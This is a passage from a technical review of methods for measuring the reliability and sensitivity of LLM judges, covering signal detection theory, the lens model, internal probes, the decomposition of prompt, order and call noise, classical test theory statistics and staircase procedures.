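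The AUC values are unsettled as well. For Mistral at temperature 1, the March study reports .713, while the reanalysis gives .855 with the original correctness labels and .792 with corrected ones. The gap between .713 and .855 is as large as the rise that the March study attributes to temperature. The reanalysis also measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that a model's confidence removes. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, this share varied by at most .027 for three of the four models and by .103 for the base model, the only one whose confidence clearly became more informative as temperature rose.

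Cacioli corrected the labels because the automated scorer had a length bias. It often rejected correct answers that came inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. The March paper had assumed that such misses affected all conditions alike. In the reanalysis, the bias made Mistral look slightly more sensitive than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a dₐ of 1.48 against 1.39. With the corrected labels, Mistral's dₐ was lower, at 1.12 against 1.35.

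Using log-probability as the evidence variable confounds correctness with fluency, so a d′ computed from it reflects sensitivity to both. Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct reference answers with those of each model's own wrong answers and found that dₐ was near zero in most conditions. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model's own wrong answers are phrased the way the model writes, which raises their probability.

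### Cue validity and cue use

A judge can fail because the text contains no useful signs of the right answer, or because the judge relies on the wrong signs. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* separates these cases. The judge cannot see the truth directly and infers it from observable cues. *Cue validity* is how strongly a cue correlates with the truth, and *cue use* is how strongly it influences the judgment. A standard equation combines the two:

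rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here rₐ is the correlation between judgment and truth, Rₑ is how well the listed cues predict the truth, and Rₛ is how well they predict the judgments. G is the correlation between those two predictions, and C measures agreement that the listed cues do not explain. A negative G means the judge weights the cues against their validity. With Rₑ = .40, Rₛ = .50 and G = −.58, the first term is −.12, so the judge would do better by ignoring these cues.

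Laubrock applies this model to language models in *Represented but misread*. The main task was to decide whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their *post-trained* versions. Developers had turned these versions into assistants by training them further on example dialogues and, in most cases, on preferences or rewards.

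For a language model, Laubrock divides the lens into two steps. The model first encodes the cues in its internal activations and then reads an answer out of them. An analyst can test the encoding with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict the truth and then tested on held-out texts. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

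The texts contained valid cues, most of which were ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs did about as well or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least .99 on the other two sets.

The models' own answers did not reflect these cues. Laubrock measured each answer by the log-odds of "AI" against "human", averaged over both orders of the two options, and computed d′ as √2·z(AUC). The binary answers would have been little use because, in 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The table gives d′ for identical prompts before and after post-training.

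| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

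A negative G means the models tended to judge human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. In this set, the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, G was −.58.

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Laubrock used the model family as the unit of analysis, which is sensible because the 18 comparisons in the table are not independent. When Laubrock reworded the prompt, the average decrease was similar, at 0.29 across three wordings, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three. The result describes an average tendency and does not predict how post-training will affect a given model on a given kind of text.

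In a further test on hotel reviews, all the models were near chance at telling genuine reviews from fakes. After post-training, the four models that Laubrock analysed for cue use treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length was a proxy with almost no validity (r = .03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue.

### Does the framework fit these answers?

Before relying on d′, Laubrock tested whether it stays the same when bias changes. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI. An observer who believes the prompt should say "AI" more readily as the stated share rises, but should not get better or worse at telling the texts apart.

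Raising the share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average. The shift was reliable in 42 of 72 comparisons, and in 24 others c could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The change in d′ averaged 0.14 and had no consistent direction, but its 95% interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had nearly uniform answers, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

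A change of 0.14 is small compared with a shift of 1.19 in c, but it is two-fifths of the average effect of post-training. Testers comparing two judges should give them identical prompts and average over the answer orders, as Laubrock did, and should give little weight to a difference of 0.1 or 0.2.

The size of the shift is informative too. By Bayes' rule, an ideal observer's log-odds are a sum of two terms:

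ln[P(AI | text)/P(human | text)] = ln[P(text | AI)/P(text | human)] + ln[P(AI)/P(human)].

The stated share affects only the last term. Raising it from 20% to 80% should add ln(.8/.2) − ln(.2/.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of every text. The base models' log-odds shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40, but by nearly the same amount for every text. In five of the six post-trained models, they shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts. A pure criterion shift adds the same amount to every text, so the sentence about the share had another effect in these models as well. The shift also depended on the sentence's wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 when the sentence named the AI share first and 5.61 when it named the human share first.

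A model's criterion can also include a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, and then asked the reverse, for example whether it was a mistake. If τ is the threshold on the evidence and b is the bias toward answering "No", the normal question measures τ + b and the reversed one measures τ − b. Half the sum gives τ, and half the difference gives b. Four models were reluctant to approve the tool mainly because of their bias toward "No". The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. A tester could check a preference judge in the same way by also asking which answer is worse.

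### Misplaced thresholds and inverted orderings

A criterion shift cannot explain a negative d′ of the kind Laubrock measured. The shift adds a constant to the log-odds of every text, which leaves the order of the texts unchanged, and AUC depends only on that order. If AUC is below .5, no threshold will give a positive sensitivity.

This argument needs graded evidence, because with a single pair of H and F and unequal spreads, d′ can be negative for an observer who is better than chance. Suppose the no-signal evidence has mean 0 and spread 1, the signal evidence has mean 0.5 and spread 1.67, and the observer says yes to anything above −1.5. Then H = .885 and F = .933, so the simple d′ is −0.30, although AUC is .60. A tester should rule out unequal spreads as the cause of a negative d′ before concluding from binary verdicts that a judge orders answers inversely, particularly if the judge nearly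 always gives the same verdict.

Many apparent failures come from the threshold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time because its log-odds of "yes" were always positive. Those log-odds still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of .887, compared with .964 for a probe. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by re-centring the log-odds. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the log-odds was only .008.

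Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Laubrock's results show a fault that Villuri and colleagues' correction cannot fix. The table compares three cases in which a model gave the same answer to all or nearly all items, even though half of the items were true. The AUC for Apertus is converted from its d′.

| Case | Answers | AUC of log-odds | AUC of probe | Likely fault |
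|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logical conclusions | always "yes" | .89 | .96 | Misplaced threshold |
| Qwen3-0.6B, end point of a path of 4–6 moves | always "yes" | .54 | .58 | Little sign that the model works out the answer |
| Apertus base model, negated statements | nearly always "false" | .27 | 1.00 | Inverted ordering |

Accuracy would be about 50% in all three. Villuri and colleagues also had the model answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for supported and "A" for unsupported. With one order of the options, the AUC of the 4-billion-parameter version fell to .03, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. This suggests that it had swapped the meanings of the two letters.

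### How training sets the direction

The negated statements in the table were sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training improved the answers on these statements, the opposite of its effect on authorship. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but d′ for the base models' answers was −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, d′ rose to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test can give, and 3.36 for OLMo 2. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly before post-training, so they could not improve.

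The base models' error probably came from a cue that works for most sentences. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones, where it separated true from false the wrong way round in both Apertus and OLMo 2. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is a valid cue for "Bokaro is in India" but misleads when the sentence contains "not".

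To find where fine-tuning had its effect, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 before fine-tuning to −0.04 after it. At the middle of the network, giving the fine-tuned version the base version's states for the text itself left d′ near zero (−0.11), but giving it the base version's states for the question and answer cue that follow the text restored d′ to 0.41. By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text, not how it represented the text. In the lower layers, part of the change was also in the states for the text.

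OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock found no requests to judge authorship. This difference fits the two results but does not prove what caused them. To test it, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels.

| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
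|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on two kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the third, chats. A probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model also pointed the wrong way on chats. Its scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at .04 with those of the models trained on random ones. The models trained on correct labels seem to have judged chats by the features that distinguish AI from human news. The study does not show that ordinary post-training lowers d′ for this reason, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the drop seen in the official fine-tuned model.

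### Consequences for preference judges

Suppose a judge prefers the less accurate answer in most *conflict trials*, comparisons in which one answer has more of the intended quality and the other has more of a proxy feature. If its graded preferences also rank accurate answers below inaccurate ones, neither a stricter prompt nor a correction for position will help. The judge may be able to recognise accuracy but follow length instead, which could have been a valid cue in its training data, just as the news cues were valid for news. Reversing its verdicts would improve its results on this test but worsen them on tests where the longer answer is better.

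Asking the judge directly which answer is more accurate, as Cao and colleagues did, would not show whether it represents the difference, because Laubrock's models often gave wrong direct answers when a probe was right. Low agreement between judges about factual accuracy may therefore reflect how they answer the question more than what they represent.

For a reward model, a tester would train a probe on the model's activations to separate accurate from inaccurate answers, test it on held-out topics, and compare its AUC with the score's AUC on the same answers. A high AUC for the probe and a low one for the score would mean that the model encodes accuracy but gives it little weight. A classifier that uses only word frequencies should serve as a baseline, since it often matched the probes in Laubrock's study. If the baseline matches the probe here too, the probe may be detecting the vocabulary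 of accurate answers rather than their accuracy.

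## Telling a real effect from the noise of repeated calls and chosen test items

Suppose a tester rewords a judge's instructions and 10% of its verdicts change. Some would have changed anyway, because repeating the same call can produce a different verdict. The 10% also depends on which answers are in the test, because verdicts on closely matched pairs of answers change more easily. Both problems affect any experiment that measures an effect by counting changed verdicts.

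### Four sources of disagreement

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, use a crossed design to separate the sources of changed verdicts. They wrote several judge prompts that should all mean the same thing, showed each pair of answers in both orders under every prompt, and repeated each combination several times. They collected over a million judgments from six judges on three benchmarks.

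A verdict can be the first candidate, the second candidate, a tie or an invalid output. If p_v is the overall share of verdict v for a pair of answers, the chance that two calls disagree, each with its own random prompt and order, is 1 − Σ p_v². This total splits exactly into four parts:

U_total = U_prompt + U_order + U_int + U_call.

U_call is the chance that two calls disagree when the prompt and the order are the same. U_prompt is the average squared distance between the verdict shares under each prompt and the overall shares, and U_order is the same quantity for the order of the answers. The interaction, U_int, measures how much the effect of order differs from prompt to prompt.

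Two judges can each choose answer A half the time for different reasons. The first chooses at random on every call, so its U_call is .5 and the other parts are zero. The second always chooses A with half of the prompts and always chooses B with the rest, so its U_prompt is .5. Repeating a call with the same prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness but not the second judge's dependence on the prompt.

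The table shows results for four real judges on the same 50 items from LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, with six prompts and four calls per cell. The last column is the usual estimate of U_prompt, before a correction explained below.

| Judge | Call | Prompt | Order | Interaction | Total | Prompt, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | .191 | .005 | .047 | .007 | .250 | .025 |
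| GPT-OSS-120B | .080 | −.001 | .009 | .002 | .091 | .007 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .015 | .018 | .110 | .017 | .160 | .019 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .059 | .010 | .088 | .008 | .165 | .016 |

Three-quarters of Qwen's disagreement is noise between repeated calls, which a tester can average out by making more calls. More than two-thirds of Gemma's disagreement comes from answer order, and repeating calls in a single order would not reduce it.

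### How call noise passes for sensitivity to wording

The usual estimate of U_prompt puts the observed verdict shares into its definition. With only a few calls per prompt, those shares vary by chance. A judge with a 50% chance of choosing A under every prompt will often choose it in one of four calls under one prompt and three of four under another, which looks like an effect of wording.

The size of this error follows from the design. Each prompt's shares come from R calls in each of two orders, so sampling noise adds U_call/(2R) to their expected squared distance from the true shares. The estimate measures distance from the observed average of K prompts instead, which reduces the excess by a factor of (K − 1)/K. The upward bias is therefore

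(K − 1)U_call / (2KR).

Adding prompts slightly increases the bias, while adding calls per cell reduces it. Even with more calls, the bias is larger for a judge whose answers vary a lot between calls than for a consistent one.

Squaring an observed share counts each call as agreeing with itself. If a cell's two calls return A and B, the squared shares sum to .5 even though the calls disagree. Feng and colleagues correct for this by counting agreement only between different calls, which requires at least two calls per cell.

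They checked the correction with a control in which six prompts treated as different were byte-identical, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two calls per cell, the usual estimate for Qwen was .0406 and the corrected estimate was −.0053. An unbiased estimate of a zero effect will sometimes be negative, so the negative value doesn't indicate a problem.

The correction reverses the ranking of Qwen and Gemma-3 in the table above. Without it, Qwen seems more sensitive to wording (.025 against .019), but the corrected values are .005 for Qwen and .018 for Gemma-3. The 95% interval for the corrected difference excludes zero if it accounts only for variation between repeated calls on the same 50 items. If it also accounts for the choice of items, it runs from −.0256 to .0005, which just includes zero. The reversal is therefore well established for these items but slightly less certain for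 similar ones.

### A nearly fivefold rise that the usual estimate misses

The bias does the most harm when an experiment changes the amount of call noise. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B at temperatures 1 and 0 on 40 items, with K = 48 prompts and R = 4 calls per cell. In this design, the bias is 47/384, or .1224, times U_call.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| U_call | .3539 | .0057 |
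| Corrected U_prompt | .0113 | .0539 |
| Bias, .1224 × U_call | .0433 | .0007 |
| Uncorrected U_prompt | .0546 | .0546 |

Sensitivity to wording rose by a factor of 4.8 (interval 3.3 to 8.5 for these items and prompts). The usual estimate stayed the same to four decimals because a fall in bias happened to cancel the rise in the true effect. Sensitivity also rose in further runs on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts. A second judge, Gemma4-31B, showed a smaller rise of .014.

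Lowering the temperature can raise a judge's sensitivity to wording without changing what the model prefers. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are +0.5 under one prompt and −0.5 under another. At temperature 1, the judge chooses A 62% of the time under the first prompt and 38% under the second. This gives U_call = .47 for the randomness within each prompt and U_prompt = .03 for the difference between prompts. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by five, so the judge chooses A 92% and 8% of the time. U_call then falls to .14 and U_prompt rises to .36.

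A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get cleaner data should therefore expect a steeper psychometric function whose position depends more on the wording of the prompt. A just-noticeable difference measured with one prompt at temperature zero can look very precise but still change when someone rephrases the instructions.

Cooling also strengthened Qwen's order effect, from .055 to .178, which matters when votes are combined. In groups of four votes (two prompts, each in both orders), ties between the candidates rose from 19% to 39%. Cooling changed accuracy by −1.9 points when ties counted as no decision and by +8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is (interval 1.7 to 18.0), and it comes entirely from the rule for ties.

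Letting a judge reason before it answers can also add call noise. On 32 pairs, a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens raised Gemma4-31B's U_call from .013 to .093. An audit of a reasoning judge therefore needs repeated calls, even if the same model was steady without reasoning.

These results assume that the prompts ask for the same judgment. Feng and colleagues checked this with automated tests, not human reviewers, so some of the corrected prompt effect may be a reasonable response to slight differences in meaning.

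### Statistics that describe the test items

More calls do not help if a statistic mainly reflects the items in the test. Zhu (2026) demonstrates this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using answers whose correct labels are known by construction.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contains a random subset of them. A plausible sentence on the same topic often replaces a missing claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked every claim as present or absent. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of the marks on those answers were wrong.

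Classical test theory offers a reliability coefficient for such data, KR-20:

KR-20 = m/(m − 1) · (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²).

Here m is the number of claims on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing claim j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the claims occur independently, s² equals the sum and the coefficient is 0. If an answer with one claim tends to have the others too, s² is larger and the coefficient approaches 1.

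KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's marks and .5231 for the correct labels. A perfect scorer would therefore also get about .52, so the number is a poor measure of the judge's reliability. It mostly reflects how Zhu built the answers, in which the presence of one claim made another only slightly more likely.

The two KR-20 values are close partly by luck. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about .470, but this judge's errors cluster in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the data, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.073 to +.074, so the result does not show that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

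Zhu then simulated judges with various error rates on sets of answers that ranged from uniform to very mixed in quality.

| Spread of answer quality | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .000 | .007 | −.011 | .015 |
| 0.2 | .111 | .098 | .062 | .068 |
| 0.4 | .366 | .317 | .253 | .174 |
| 0.6 | .575 | .522 | .451 | .325 |
| 0.8 | .722 | .679 | .608 | .457 |

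The choice of answers alone moves KR-20 from .01 to .68 at the real judge's error rate. A judge with 20% errors on very mixed answers gets about the same KR-20 as one with 10% errors on a narrower set (.457 and .451).

Zhu recommends computing every coefficient on both the correct labels and the judge's verdicts. The table does this for KR-20, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, with a pass mark of five claims. The dependability index compares how far answers lie from the pass mark with and without measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a much longer checklist.

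| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
| Agreement with the correct pass or fail | .928 | 1 |

On two of these statistics, the judge scores higher than a scorer who makes no mistakes. Only the last row compares the judge's verdicts with the truth.

The same check is useful for preference judges. According to Cao and colleagues' figures, a judge that agreed with every label in the Nectar dataset would choose the wordier answer in 79% of the pairs that differ in verbosity. A tester who reported that 79% as the judge's length bias would be mistaking a property of Nectar's labels for a bias in the judge.

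The check is less informative for d′, because correct labels always give perfect sensitivity, but d′ still depends on which pairs are used. If each step on a quality ladder adds one unit of d′, the same judge has a d′ of 1 on pairs one step apart and 4 on pairs four steps apart. A JND expressed in steps avoids this problem, but it can still change with the choice of tasks, since a missing date in an invitation may be easier to notice than a missing caveat in a medical answer.

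The judge's hits and false alarms were much more informative than its KR-20. It accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which gives a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.9. The d′ is imprecise because the judge rejected a present claim only about once, but the judge was clearly lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than replacing the judge. These rates exclude the 30 answers with unusable output. Counting all their marks as wrong would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

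### Subtracting repeat disagreement, or reporting it alongside

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how much rewording the instructions changes a judge's answers, and subtracts the noise of repeated calls. It tested 25 judges on 880 items in four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two answers. Each judge received every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. The score is agreement between the wordings minus agreement between exact repeats. On coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 79.2% of items across wordings and 99.8% across repeats, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

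This score measures the same thing as Feng and colleagues' prompt component. If pᵥ and qᵥ are the shares of verdict v under the two wordings, the expected score is

Σ pᵥqᵥ − ½(Σ pᵥ² + Σ qᵥ²) = −½ Σ (pᵥ − qᵥ)²,

which is −2 times U_prompt for two prompts in a single order. So the subtraction removes call noise correctly on average.

A score near zero still doesn't prove that a judge is robust to rewording, because noise also shrinks the true difference between p and q. In the two-prompt example above, the same underlying preferences would give a score of −.06 at temperature 1 and −.72 at temperature 0.2. One DeepSeek judge scored −.002 on coherence but agreed with itself on only 63% of exact repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret scores when repeat agreement is below 90%, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and selects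 on part of the score, but dropping it did not change any of their overall conclusions.

They also ran Haiku inside an agent framework instead of calling it directly. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, and agreement across repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss of agreement from rewording, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less consistent on both measures.

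*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often a judge's verdicts change when an item is modified and how often they change when the same item is repeated. The software makes some changes that should not affect a verdict, such as reordering the scoring criteria, and others that should lower a score, such as adding a requirement that the answer does not meet. A separate model checks the generated changes, because a careless rewrite can alter more than intended. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations, reordering the criteria changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the unmodified items were repeated.

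The next table shows three judges choosing between pairs of answers based on web searches.

| Judge | Changed on repetition | Changed after a harmless edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2% | 10.5% | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.6% | 8.1% | 5.5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13.8% | 13.4 points |

Gemma's verdicts change least when calls are repeated but most after edits. DeepSeek appears more robust than GPT-5.6 Luna in the middle column, but not after the noise rate is subtracted. The subtracted figures are only approximate, because the noise rate depends on whether a call is compared with the judge's usual verdict or with another call. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a single call differs from that verdict 10% of the time, but two calls differ from each other 18% of the time.

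Reporting only stability can also make an insensitive judge look good. On the graded conversations, Gemma changed its verdict after 2.4–2.8% of harmless edits, the lowest rate of the three judges. But it also detected the fewest harmful edits, about half, compared with roughly two-thirds for DeepSeek. Hassell and colleagues found that detection rates changed by 7.5 points on average when a different model wrote the edits. The two sets of edits evidently did different amounts of damage, which fixed quality steps are meant to prevent.

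### Repeating calls when two answers are nearly equal

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) focused on close comparisons. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1, and also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In the comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict on that pair.

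Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist. That may be true of a single verdict, which shows which answer won but not by how much. But the scores are weak evidence that the answers were equal, because they averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, leaving little room for a better answer to score higher. A judge that consistently prefers one answer in a direct comparison may be responding to a difference that doesn't appear in the scores.

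The 13.6% also combines call noise with any effect of answer order, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials. A judge that always chose the first answer would appear to switch its preference about half the time. At temperature zero, one pair still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to variation in the provider's systems, but a strong order effect could produce the same figure. Separate counts for each order would distinguish the two explanations.

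A majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the majority of all 50 calls with 95% probability. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 calls were not enough. A threshold experiment doesn't need this certainty, because the judge's choices should be split near the point of subjective equality, and the useful result there is the proportion of each choice rather than the majority.

If the aim is an average over many items, adding items usually helps more than repeating calls. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer half the time, and lasting differences between items account for 40% of the variance in its verdicts. With r calls per item, the variance of the average is 1 + 0.4(r − 1) times what it would be for independent verdicts. *GYROval* (2026) gives this *design effect*, a standard formula from survey sampling, in a discussion of evaluations that treat repeated measurements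 as new evidence. For 1,000 calls in total, it gives:

| Items | Calls per item | Design effect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | ±3.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.4 | ±3.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | ±6.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 20.6 | ±14.1 points |

A tester who treated all the calls as independent would report ±3.1 points in every row. Making two calls per item lowers precision only slightly and allows the correction for call noise, so two is a reasonable minimum.

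However, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adding test items does not reduce the error from using one prompt or one judge. In applications to safety ratings and political annotation, ignoring these sources of error made standard errors 53–70% too small. For the safety ratings, Messing projected that three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Going to five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. An audit of one named judge needs several prompts but no other judges, because variation between judges matters only for claims about LLM judges in general.

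### Errors to check in a perturbation study

- Clustered items. Answers to the same question, or rewrites of the same text, tend to produce similar verdicts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the standard error by adding up how far verdicts in the same cluster deviate together. The correction itself becomes unreliable with few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. Judges can form clusters too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judges by developer, only two of the four tasks still showed a rewording cost clearly above their threshold of 2 points, whereas all four had done so when each judge counted as independent.

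- Too few repeats. With one call per condition, a study can't separate the effect of a change from call noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects accuracy, therefore calls its estimate of the prompt effect an upper bound. If a treatment also alters the amount of noise, as a lower temperature or a reasoning step does, even the direction of an uncorrected difference may be wrong.

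- Pooled strata. An average over different kinds of item can describe none of them, as with the 66.7% false-preference rate that came entirely from blank answers. Yagubyan's 13.6% similarly combines 14 pairs with a rate of 2.9% and 15 with a rate of 23.6%. But Yagubyan sorted the pairs by their flip rates, which guarantees a gap between the groups. A tester should define the groups beforehand by something else, such as the type of task or the size of the quality difference.

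- A non-significant difference read as equality. A small enough study will find no difference between any two judges. An equivalence test, which Usami and colleagues also call for, avoids this error. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) runs it as two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, the whole 90% interval must then lie inside the margin. In the JudgeSense data, rewording cost 3.4 points on relevance, with a standard error of 1.0 across eight developers, so the 90% interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, these data show neither that the cost is negligible nor that it is large enough to matter. An earlier version of JudgeSense had reported no meaningful effect for factuality on the basis of three judges from one developer. The larger study found a cost of 5.7 points, and its authors withdrew the earlier claim.

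## Staircase procedures and whether they suit a model

Testing a judge on every difference in both orders, with several prompts and repeats, can take thousands of calls, many of them on pairs where its verdict never varies. People tire after a few hundred trials, so psychologists often use a *staircase*, which picks each difference based on the previous responses. Right answers make the next comparison harder and wrong ones make it easier, so most trials end up near the threshold.

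### A run of twelve trials

Under the *two-down, one-up* rule, the tester reduces the difference after two correct choices in a row and increases it after every wrong one. In the invented run below, a judge must pick which of two answers has fewer factual errors. The answers come in random order, and the difference starts at six errors and changes by one at each step.

| Trial | Difference in errors | Verdict | Next difference |
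|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | right | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | right | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | right | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | right | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | wrong | 5 (reversal) |
| 6 | 5 | right | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | right | 4 (reversal) |
| 8 | 4 | right | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | right | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | wrong | 4 (reversal) |
| 11 | 4 | right | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | right | 3 (reversal) |

A *reversal* is a trial after which the run changes direction. The four reversals here happened at differences of 4, 5, 3 and 4 errors, and their average, 4.0, is the estimated threshold. Testers often discard the early reversals because they depend on the arbitrary starting point. Averaging only the last two would give 3.5.

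Real runs are longer, and some do not reach a stable level. *The Influence of Interior Noise on Just-Noticeable Speed Differences* (2026) estimated each driver's threshold from the last six reversals, after removing outliers. Every run met its formal stopping rule, yet 10 of the 90 runs at 40 km/h failed to stabilize, nine of them in the condition without sound. Plotting a run before averaging it can help catch such cases.

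The threshold here is the difference at which the judge is right 70.7% of the time. The run moves down after two right answers in a row and up after a wrong one. If the judge is right with probability p at the current difference, it gives two right answers in a row with probability p². The two moves are therefore equally likely when p² = .5, so p = √.5 = .707. The run tends to move down from larger differences and up from smaller ones, so it stays near the threshold.

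A *weighted* staircase can aim at other rates. It moves after every answer, but its upward and downward steps differ in size, and it balances where

p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up).

To target 75% correct, a staircase's upward step must be three times its downward step. In *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations*, Osses and Varnet (2024) had twelve people tell "aba" from "ada" in noise and used a ratio of 2.41, which targets 70.7%. Over thousands of trials, each person's actual rate was between 71.0% and 71.6%. Equal steps target 50%, which is chance in a forced choice. Lilljebjörn and colleagues used equal steps in their truck study, so their staircase moved the trials towards differences at which the drivers could only guess.

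For an unbiased judge with a logistic curve, the 70.7% point lies 0.88/β from zero and the just-noticeable difference (JND) is 1.10/β. Multiplying a two-down, one-up threshold by 1.25 therefore gives the JND.

### Bayesian alternatives

A staircase with fixed steps chooses the next stimulus using only the last answer or two, while *Psi* and *QUEST+* use every answer so far. After each answer, they update the probability of every candidate psychometric function on a grid, then choose the stimulus that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Psi estimates the curve's position and slope. QUEST+ also estimates the *lapse rate*, the share of errors on easy trials.

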